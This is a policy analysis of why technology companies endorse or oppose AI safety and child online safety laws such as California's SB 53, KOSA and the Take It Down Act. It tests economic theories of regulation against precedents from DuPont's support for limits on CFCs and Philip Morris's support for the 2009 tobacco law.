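# Why large technology companies endorse some AI safety laws, and what their endorsements predict

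## What does it mean for a company to endorse a law?

An endorsement is a company's public statement, in its own name, that it supports a particular bill or law. Since 2024, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have debated laws on the safety of AI systems and online platforms. Some passed, some failed, and several are still in Congress. The companies these laws would bind, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, take public positions on them.

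Endorsements are puzzling because the same companies also oppose laws that look similar to the ones they endorse. In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, which covered frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time). In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported three state measures on much the same subject: California's SB 53 (the successor to SB 1047), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

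Companies' positions on child safety bills are similarly mixed. Meta has lobbied for the App Store Accountability Act, a federal bill that would make Apple's and Google's app stores verify users' ages. Yet it helped to derail the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would put duties on social media platforms like its own, in 2024 and opposed it again in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Apple took the opposite side on both bills. *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026), by Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that opposes KOSA, lists Apple among the bill's supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Apple's Cook Presses Congress Over Child Online Safety Bill* (2025) reports that Apple's chief executive lobbied in person against the app-store bill. Google, however, backed a California law, AB 1043, that puts an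 age-check duty on its own Android system, so companies don't only support bills that burden somebody else.

### The ladder of positions

A company can take several positions on a bill between full support and open opposition. These are fairly easy to tell apart in California because companies that write to state officials often put their position in capitals in the subject line. For example, OpenAI (2026) put "SUPPORT" at the head of its August 28 letter on SB 1119, a bill about children and companion chatbots.

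Endorsement is the strongest form of support. On September 8, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was "endorsing SB 53" and urged California to pass it. A company can endorse a bill and still have reservations. In the same post, Anthropic said that it would prefer federal rules and that developers should have to give more detail about their safety tests than the bill required. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI backed the bill in its agenda about eight months after the governor had signed it, when the company had to comply anyway, so that endorsement is weak evidence of anything. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is stronger evidence because it came before that bill became law.

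An executive's remark counts as an endorsement only if the executive is speaking for the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reports that Elon Musk posted that California should "probably pass" SB 1047. Musk founded the AI developer xAI, but he presented this as his personal view.

A weaker form of endorsement is to support only some of the proposals under consideration. Before a House hearing on child safety in December 2025, OpenAI sent a letter supporting the AWARE Act, the Assessing Safety Tools for Parents Act and the Promoting a Safe Internet for Minors Act. The hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) also lists letters from other organisations about KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act, which are much more contentious. Neither bill appears in the entry for OpenAI's letter.

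A company that takes a "support if amended" position declines to support a bill as written but names the changes that would win its support. Anthropic (2024) used this label for SB 1047 in July 2024. It set out the changes it wanted over several pages and committed to supporting the bill if the legislature made all of them. If the legislature made only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

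The legislature made some of the amendments to SB 1047 that Anthropic had requested. In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) dropped its "support if amended" label and did not adopt a new one. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", said that it was not certain of this, and listed the points for and against. The letter leans towards the bill, but it is about as close to neutral as a company with a stake in the matter gets. A company can also move towards neutrality by dropping its opposition, as Meta did with KOSA in June 2026. Fight for the Future then counted Meta as a supporter, while Axios reported only that the opposition had ended. Axios's reading is safer, since a company can stop fighting a bill without wanting it.

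OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 has the same date as Anthropic's second letter, and its subject line ends in "OPPOSE". OpenAI mainly argued that rules for frontier models affect national security and so belong with the federal government. The letter's tone is still friendly. OpenAI praised "the intent behind some of its provisions" and named three federal bills it supported. Readers who look only for warm words about safety would probably mistake the letter for an endorsement.

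At the lowest level of support, a company says nothing about a bill and leaves a trade association to oppose it. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows how this can look from outside. Its summary lists one frontier developer, Anthropic, in support and none in opposition. The listed opponents are all associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended. CCIA's members have included Google and Meta.

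Membership in a trade association is poor evidence of what a company thinks about a given bill, though. *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025) announced in September 2025 that both companies backed AB 1043. That same month, NetChoice (2025), an association that has had both as members, included AB 1043 in a letter asking for vetoes.

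### How binding the different instruments are

A US state bill becomes law when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it, or when the legislature overrides a veto. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A state law binds companies that do business in the state, but developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so a rule in California can change what users get everywhere. States also copy each other's laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, California, New York and Illinois now share one basic template for frontier AI laws.

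A federal bill must pass both chambers of Congress and normally get the president's signature, which is much harder. KOSA passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but failed in the House. In June 2026 the House passed its own child-safety package by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). That August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the stricter Senate version of KOSA, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

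Federal bills especially interest companies because of preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed, as the House's child-safety package does, or a ceiling that they may not. A draft AI bill that two House members released in June 2026 would combine a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development with twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A company that endorses a federal bill may therefore want the duties in it, or may mostly want it to displace state laws.

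The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI describes itself as the first US company to have signed. Signing the code is a weaker act than endorsing a bill, because the AI Act was already law.

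### The clauses that recur

Most of the bargaining is over a few clauses, and two bills with the same stated purpose can differ in all of them. Each bill also applies only above some threshold of computing power, revenue or users. SB 53 imposes its full duties on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Disclosure is the mildest demand. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't set a standard that the framework must meet. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that it and many other frontier developers already did these things, so the added cost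 to them is presumably small.

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The earlier SB 1047 initially set a 72-hour deadline for all incidents, and Anthropic asked for 15 days instead.

In an independent audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety practices or models. Illinois was the first state to require one every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published framework, but doesn't certify that the model is safe. Legislators tend to remove audit requirements from bills. California's cut one from SB 53, and New York's cut one from the RAISE Act after negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business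 and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, TechNet objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the bill, the Springfield Business Journal reports.

Takedown duties apply to platforms. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove non-consensually shared intimate images (NCII), whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request.

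The dispute over age checks is about who should do them. Pluribus News' *Google, Meta back California's Digital Age Assurance Act* notes that Utah, Texas and Louisiana put the job on app stores, with support from Meta, Snap and X. California's AB 1043 has the operating system ask for an age or birthday when someone sets up an account, sort users into four age brackets, and send a signal to apps. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, an app developer that receives the signal is legally considered to know the user's age range.

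Companies usually resist liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm they cause, more than anything else in a law. How much liability they face depends heavily on who may sue. Some laws give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue the company directly. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

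The standard of conduct also matters. The Senate's KOSA would impose a "duty of care", an obligation to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, compulsive use and depression. The House version asks for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms that includes threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drugs. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) cites an industry source as saying that companies are more familiar with the "reasonable" standard. Liability clauses can also favour a company. According to a source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), Meta offered to drop its opposition to KOSA in exchange for language making online companies immune from state-law claims over children's safety. Meta's spokesperson denied that the language amounted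 to blanket immunity.

A power to block releases would let a government keep a model off the market before it has harmed anyone. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted this power in a federal AI bill in September 2026. Developers openly disagree about it. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic asks for an agency with this power, Google prefers that developers certify themselves to a supervised body, and Meta rejects any review before release.

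### The main laws and bills

The table gives each measure's position as of late 2026. "For" and "against" cover companies and their associations, except where it names others.

| Measure | Date | Main duty | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Safety plans, audits, liability for catastrophes | No full endorsement from Anthropic, which leaned in favour; Musk personally | OpenAI | Vetoed |
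| Take It Down Act (federal) | 2025 | Remove NCII within 48 hours | Meta, Snap, Google, Microsoft | Digital-rights groups | Law |
| EU code of practice | 2025 | Transparency, copyright and safety commitments | Signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Meta declined to sign | In use, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | Anthropic; OpenAI after enactment | Chamber of Progress; TechNet unless amended | Law |
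| California AB 1043 | 2025 | Operating systems send age signals | Google, Meta | NetChoice | Law, effective 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025, amended 2026 | Much as SB 53 | OpenAI | Industry lobbying against audits | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Much as SB 53, plus yearly audits from 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet, over audits | Law, effective 2027 |
| App Store Accountability Act (federal) | 2025–26 | App stores verify ages | Meta | Apple | Pending |
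| KOSA (Senate version) | 2024–26 | Duty of care towards minors | Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap, Pinterest | Meta until June 2026; NetChoice | Through committee, August 2026 |
| KIDS Act (House package) | 2026 | "Reasonable" policies against listed harms | Children's and medical groups | NetChoice, though it prefers this to KOSA | Passed the House |

### The rival explanations

Four explanations compete for these endorsements, and more than one may fit the same case.

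- Regulatory capture: the industry bends the rules or the regulator to its own benefit and away from the public's.
- Moat-building: the company backs a rule because it costs present or future competitors more.
- Strategic accommodation: the company would prefer no law, but takes a mild one because a stricter one seems likely otherwise.
- Norm shift: the company and its staff have come to believe, lastingly, that they ought to behave differently, whether or not it pays.

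## Why would a company want to be regulated?

Economists and political scientists argued about these explanations long before AI companies had laws to endorse, mostly using industries such as oil, trucking and health insurance. Their versions are more specific than the slogans, and lead to different predictions about which clauses a self-interested company would ask for. A fifth explanation is that companies in a race may want a rule because any company that was careful alone would fall behind.

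### Stigler and the demand for regulation

The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, and treated rules that hurt the public as mistakes or as side effects of pursuing some other goal. Stigler argued that the state can coerce people, which no company can do, and that an industry able to direct this power will make more money. He therefore expected regulation to be, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

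An industry might want four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. Stigler argued that the drawback of cash is that it attracts newcomers, who then share it. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. On his figures, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that the refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery. He thought any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, hadn't let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

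Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little from any one favour to make it worth finding out about it and fighting it. The industry gains enough to justify supplying political parties with the votes and money they need.

Stigler's best evidence comes from the limits that every state placed on truck weights in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in low limits. Stigler compared the states and found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result supports his theory only in part, since protecting bad roads from heavy trucks is also a good public reason for a limit. He also tested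 whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing laws earlier, but conceded that those results were "not robust".

People who cite the theory often omit two of its qualifications. Stigler allowed that the state imposes some regulation on industries that don't want it, though he considered this exceptional. He also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import oil equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with only 3.8% for the largest. A law that an industry has obtained for itself may therefore favor small existing firms while shutting out new ones.

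Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight but not his absolutism. Rules on new drugs may protect patients while burdening small innovators more than large firms. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to exit. A rule that benefits large companies may also serve the public, so the benefit alone doesn't establish capture.

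### Raising rivals' costs

Moat-building benefits one company rather than a whole industry. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a short paper on antitrust law, explains the logic by comparing two strategies a dominant firm can use against a rival. In predatory pricing, the firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up, and recovers its losses only later, if at all. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because a firm with higher costs produces less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or take more of the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

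Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that accept the market price. Suppose a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by Δc. By squeezing the small firms, it also raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original output *x*, by Δp. The dominant firm's profit then changes by

*x*(Δp − Δc),

so the rule pays whenever the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. The price rises further when the rule adds more to the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit, and when customers are slower to stop buying. A fixed cost, such as the cost of writing an annual report, does nothing to the cost of an extra unit. It can still drive small firms out or deter new ones from entering.

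Exemptions can determine whether a company gains from a rule. Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $20 million but drives customers away from its smaller rivals, and those customers bring the incumbent $30 million in profit. The incumbent is $10 million better off and should support the rule even if it does nothing for safety. If legislators then exempt the smaller rivals, those rivals keep their customers and the incumbent is $20 million worse off. A company that wants a rule to hold back its competitors should therefore oppose exemptions for the rivals it fears. It may not mind exempting tiny startups if its real competitor is another large company.

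Salop and Scheffman also showed that a rule raising every company's costs equally can raise every company's profits, if something already keeps newcomers out and the rule pushes prices up by more than average costs. Customers may gain too, if the rule makes the product worth more to them. The paper has no data, so it establishes only that the strategy can work, not how much safety rules have weakened competition in practice.

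### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can hardly campaign openly for protection from competitors, but Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how it might get that protection anyway. In 1976 Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, and he expected industry to side with him against costly rules. Instead, he found that many regulators already knew the economics, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

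His explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit when their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Regulators are content too, because such laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought the most successful campaigns of this kind begin with a real public concern whose "solution" also moves money from one group to another. In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he wrote that such alliances between high-flown values and narrow interests were still thriving.

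This theory describes coalitions, but it doesn't identify which members are Baptists and which are bootleggers. We can't infer the bootleggers' sincerity from the Baptists', and the fact that bootleggers profit doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. A company that endorses an AI safety bill alongside safety campaigners could be either. It is easier to tell which from the company's response to a proposed amendment that would keep the safety benefit but remove the commercial advantage.

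### Backing the mild law

Bootleggers and moat-builders both prefer the law they support to no law at all. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002) describes companies that support a law even though they would prefer none. If politics has narrowed the choice to two fairly strict laws, such a company will campaign for the less strict one. Hacker and Pierson call this an "induced" or "strategic" preference. When the less strict law passes, the company appears to have won, but it has lost the more important fight over which options legislators would consider.

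Suppose a mild law would cost a company 20, a strict law 200, and no law nothing. If the company opposes the mild law and it fails, the strict law passes with some probability *p*, so the expected cost is 200*p*. If the company backs the mild law and it passes, the cost is 20. The company should back the mild law when 200*p* is greater than 20, which is when the strict law has more than a 10% chance of passing. So a company that would prefer no law can still sincerely campaign for the mild one, even when there is almost a 90% chance that the strict law wouldn't pass.

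The example assumes that the mild law removes the threat completely. If the strict law still has a 5% chance of replacing it later, the mild law is worth backing only when *p* exceeds 14.5%. That may be why companies often want a mild law to come with preemption or another barrier to a stricter one.

Support that arrives after a law has passed is even harder to interpret. Hacker and Pierson list several reasons why companies later support a law they opposed: they may have given up on repeal, softened the law while officials were implementing it, or really changed their minds. The companies that the law hurt most may also have gone out of business. OpenAI's late support for SB 53 fits more than one of these explanations. But businesses sometimes endorse a law because they want it. Hacker and Pierson cite a 1910 survey in which 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation for industrial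 accidents. Most firms found injury lawsuits expensive and unpredictable, and wanted a law to replace them.

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, proposed that outsiders can distinguish a retreat from real support by comparing what an organisation says before and after the political odds change, and what it says to different audiences at the same time. He applied this method to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which became law in July 1965.

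Until late 1964 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed any programme like Medicare. In January 1964 a Chamber representative told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". That November the Democrats won a landslide, and Medicare became almost certain to pass. Within weeks the NAM urged its members to back a more limited, voluntary plan from John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee in charge. By May 1965 the same Chamber representative was telling Congress that some retired people did have trouble paying for care. But the NAM still asked its members to resist Medicare, and nearly all of them opposed it in its January 1965 poll.

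Broockman's most useful evidence is a letter that a NAM official sent to Byrnes in February 1965. It lists five merits of Byrnes's plan that industry could "strongly" support. All five are advantages over the administration's bill rather than over having no programme.

Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, disputes this account. He argues that business was deeply divided, that large corporations often supported Medicare because it served their economic interests, and that scholars wrongly treat national associations' official positions as the opinion of business. He also objects that the official's letter didn't state the NAM's own position. His point about associations is good and applies equally to TechNet or NetChoice today. But it doesn't explain why the associations changed position so soon after an election, when the programme's cost to employers hadn't changed. Broockman's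 reading is more convincing for the associations, though Swenson's may well be right for some of the corporations.

Broockman notes that an organisation may withhold support from a bill it likes in order to win further concessions. A company's opposition is therefore no more reliable a guide to what it wants than its support, and a company that says "support if amended" may be happy with the bill as written.

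Accommodation can also backfire. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee, unexpectedly combined the administration's bill, Byrnes' plan and a plan from the American Medical Association into a single law. The opponents had offered their milder plans to replace the administration's bill, but Mills added them to it. In the made-up units above, their loss was 220.

### A way out of a race

The remaining explanation doesn't depend on a hidden advantage or a threat. Suppose companies A and B can each take a costly precaution before releasing a product. If both take it, customers trust their products and both companies do well. If only one takes it, the other gets to market first and wins most customers. The table gives the payoffs in made-up units.

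| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A skips it** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by skipping the precaution (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 1). B is in the same position, so both skip it and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both took it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a law fines a company 3 for skipping the precaution. A company that skips it now earns 1 less than one that takes it, whether the other company is careful (5 instead of 6) or not (0 instead of 1). Both companies therefore take the precaution, and each earns 3 more than it did without the law.

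A purely selfish company could therefore want a law that costs it money, and want that law enforced. It would still oppose a law that bound it alone, since that would leave it with a payoff of 1. A company that supports the law without taking the precaution voluntarily isn't necessarily being hypocritical.

This argument works only if the companies themselves are better off when all of them are careful. If the precaution protected only outsiders, each company might get 2 rather than 6 when both are careful, and both would prefer the race. A company that uses this argument should therefore be able to explain what it gains from everyone's caution, such as fewer accidents that scare off customers.

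Hacker and Pierson describe a similar trap among American states before the 1930s. State leaders were reluctant to pass social legislation because they feared that employers would move elsewhere or lose business to firms in other states. Employers benefited from this competition among states and had little reason to end it. The trap weakened when policy moved to the federal level, which suggests that a rule has to cover all the competitors to help much.

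### DuPont and the limits on CFCs

DuPont's support for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a standard precedent, and several of these explanations fit it. CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's supply, according to the Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #3* (1986).

US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in March 1978. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that CFCs from other products endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When it didn't, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. By December 1986 DuPont supported worldwide production limits. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs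 and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998.

In February 1988, three senators asked DuPont to go beyond the treaty and stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4 in a letter denying that the science pointed to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont*). Later that month, a scientific panel reported ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after its refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the sequence). Its target for a total phaseout was the turn of the century, according to Glas's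 *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

One well-documented reason is commercial. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers newer, more profitable markets. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont's executives first opposed the ban, then realised that limits on supply would raise CFC prices and push customers towards alternatives. One DuPont manager explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The rule protected DuPont's next product by eliminating its current one, which is an unusual way for regulation to shield a company from competitors.

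The profit motive alone doesn't explain when DuPont came to support limits on CFCs or why it wanted them to be worldwide. Accommodation helps explain the timing, since the lawsuit had put a date on possible US regulation and DuPont was supporting limits by the end of that year. The race helps explain the request for worldwide limits, since without a treaty, as NRDC notes, American companies would have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe combine DuPont's economic interest with the threat of domestic regulation and the political shock of the ozone hole, and their account fits the dates better than any single motive.

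It is harder to show that DuPont's convictions changed. Heckert's letter repeated a 1975 promise to stop production if CFCs proved a threat to health, and the company did reverse itself within weeks of new evidence. But the same evidence made stricter rules more likely, so the timing is equally consistent with sincerity and calculation. Later events are more suggestive, although they concern a different firm, Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to promote its next generation of coolants. Chemours also wanted help in holding off more environmentally friendly options.

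DuPont's profits from the change didn't make the treaty a bad one. The world has since stopped nearly all production of CFCs.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The tobacco industry is a clearer example of rivals taking opposite sides. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on June 22, 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States at the time and supported the act. Its main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Protection Act".

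The nickname fits because the act restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than the market leader does. The act also required FDA permission for any product that wasn't on sale by February 15, 2007, unless the maker could show that it was substantially equivalent to an older one. Small manufacturers got extra time to meet some requirements but no general exemption. These provisions are what one would expect from Salop and Scheffman, and the rule on new products is close to the control of entry that Stigler described.

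The timing is harder to explain as accommodation. Philip Morris and other tobacco companies fought the FDA's attempt to regulate them in the 1990s, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no such authority. By 2001, Philip Morris was asking Congress to grant that authority, even though the immediate threat from the FDA had gone. The company still faced lawsuits and had a terrible reputation, so it may have feared something worse in the longer run. A company with that fear would want the act's clause barring the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or cutting their nicotine to zero. But the act preserved smokers' right to sue, so Philip Morris didn't get protection from liability in exchange for its support.

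Philip Morris's later conduct was mixed. It stayed out when Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the advertising limits in 2009, but in 2015 it joined them in suing the FDA over guidance that would have required approval for some label changes. A company can evidently support a regulator's existence and still fight its actions, so one lawsuit doesn't prove that an endorsement was insincere.

### What each explanation predicts

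The predictions in this table follow from the theories and the two precedents. They describe tendencies, and a company with mixed motives will match more than one row.

| Explanation | Timing of the endorsement | Clauses sought | Exemptions for small firms | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Early, while the rule is still a draft; needs no outside threat | Barriers to entry, a friendly regulator, standards that industry writes | Generous to small firms already in the market, not to newcomers | Defends the law and works to keep the regulator friendly |
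| Moat-building | Once the company can comply more cheaply than its rivals | Fixed costs, licences, standards it already meets | Opposes them for any rival it fears | Complies, and wants the duties extended to rivals |
| Strategic accommodation | Soon after a stricter law becomes likely | Light duties, limited liability, preemption of stricter laws | Largely indifferent | Tries to weaken or repeal the law once the threat fades |
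| Way out of a race | When competition makes caution expensive; needs no threat | Equal duties for all competitors, inspection, real penalties | Opposes them for firms that could catch up | Complies while rivals do, and may drop the precaution if the law lapses |
| Norm shift | After new evidence or a change in staff or beliefs | Duties that reduce harm, even at a cost to itself | Depends on how much harm small firms could do | Keeps the precaution when nobody requires it |

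Several of these rows overlap. For example, moat-builders and companies in a race both want the law to cover their competitors. But a company in a race needs inspections and penalties strong enough to constrain every company, including itself, while a moat-builder is happy with paperwork that only a large legal department can handle. An offer to help smaller firms comply would suit a company in a race but weaken a moat-builder's advantage.

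Capture and accommodation both lead companies to ask for weak duties. But an accommodating company would still rather have no law, so it should lose interest in the subject when no stricter bill is pending. Accommodation also resembles norm shift whenever an accident or a scientific finding changes both beliefs and the odds of a law passing, as happened to DuPont in March 1988. Those two explanations can be told apart only later, if the threat of a law recedes and the company has to decide whether to keep its promises.

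When a law requires only what a company already does, the company gives up almost nothing by endorsing it. Its endorsement is therefore compatible with every row in the table and provides little evidence about its motives.

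## Why did large platforms back the Take It Down Act?

The Take It Down Act, the federal law on non-consensual intimate images, requires large platforms to do something most of them said they already did. Congress took up the issue after two 14-year-old girls, one in Texas and one in New Jersey, discovered fake nude pictures of themselves circulating. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, told their story to the Senate (Congressional Record, 2024). The House passed the bill 409 to 2, according to TIME (2025), and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

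### What the law requires

The first half of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. This half took effect immediately.

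The second half of the Act applies to platforms that mainly host users' content, which had until May 19, 2026 to comply. They must explain in plain language how to request a removal. A valid request includes a signature, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours. It must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies", a requirement that arguably doesn't cover cropped copies.

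The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores its duties. It also protects platforms from liability for removing an apparently unlawful image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) identifies two open questions about the law. The removal section mentions "intimate visual depictions" but not "digital forgeries", so a court could decide that it doesn't cover deepfakes, although the definitions also support the opposite reading. It is also unclear how the Act interacts with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A platform that endorsed the Act could still invoke Section 230 if the FTC took it to court.

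### Early and late endorsers

Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill on June 18, 2024. IBM and the trade association TechNet backed it from the start, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from Sen. Capito's office. Large platforms followed about six weeks later, as the Senate Commerce Committee was preparing to vote. In *Support for S. 4569*, Beckerman (2024), TikTok's policy chief for the Americas, asked for "a uniform federal standard". The committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act* quotes Microsoft as "proud to endorse" the bill and Meta as calling it "an important step forward in fighting this abuse".

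Some of the other dates have to be inferred. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists 124 numbered supporters, seemingly in the order they joined. Google is number 70, just ahead of a video game association that announced its support on September 18, 2024 (Entertainment Software Association (2024)). Google therefore probably joined around then, and the committee named it as a supporter in December. Roblox is number 90 and Snap is number 93. Amazon and X are the last two names.

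| Company | Earliest support | Where the bill stood |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Late July 2024 | Awaiting the Senate committee's vote |
| TikTok | July 30, 2024 | Awaiting the Senate committee's vote |
| Meta | By the week of the committee's vote | In the Senate committee |
| Google | Probably September 2024 | Through committee, awaiting the full Senate |
| Roblox | Probably December 2024 or January 2025 | Around the first Senate passage or the reintroduction |
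| Snap | By January 2025 | Reintroduced in the new Congress |
| Amazon | April 2025 | Through the Senate twice and a House committee once |
| X | April 2025 | Through the Senate twice and a House committee once |

The Senate first passed the bill unanimously in December 2024, but the House didn't pass it before the end of the year. The National Consumers League's *NCL urges swift passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* blamed Elon Musk, the owner of X, for intervening in the year-end negotiations. Those negotiations concerned a large government spending package, so his intervention doesn't show that he objected to this bill, though X wasn't yet among its named supporters.

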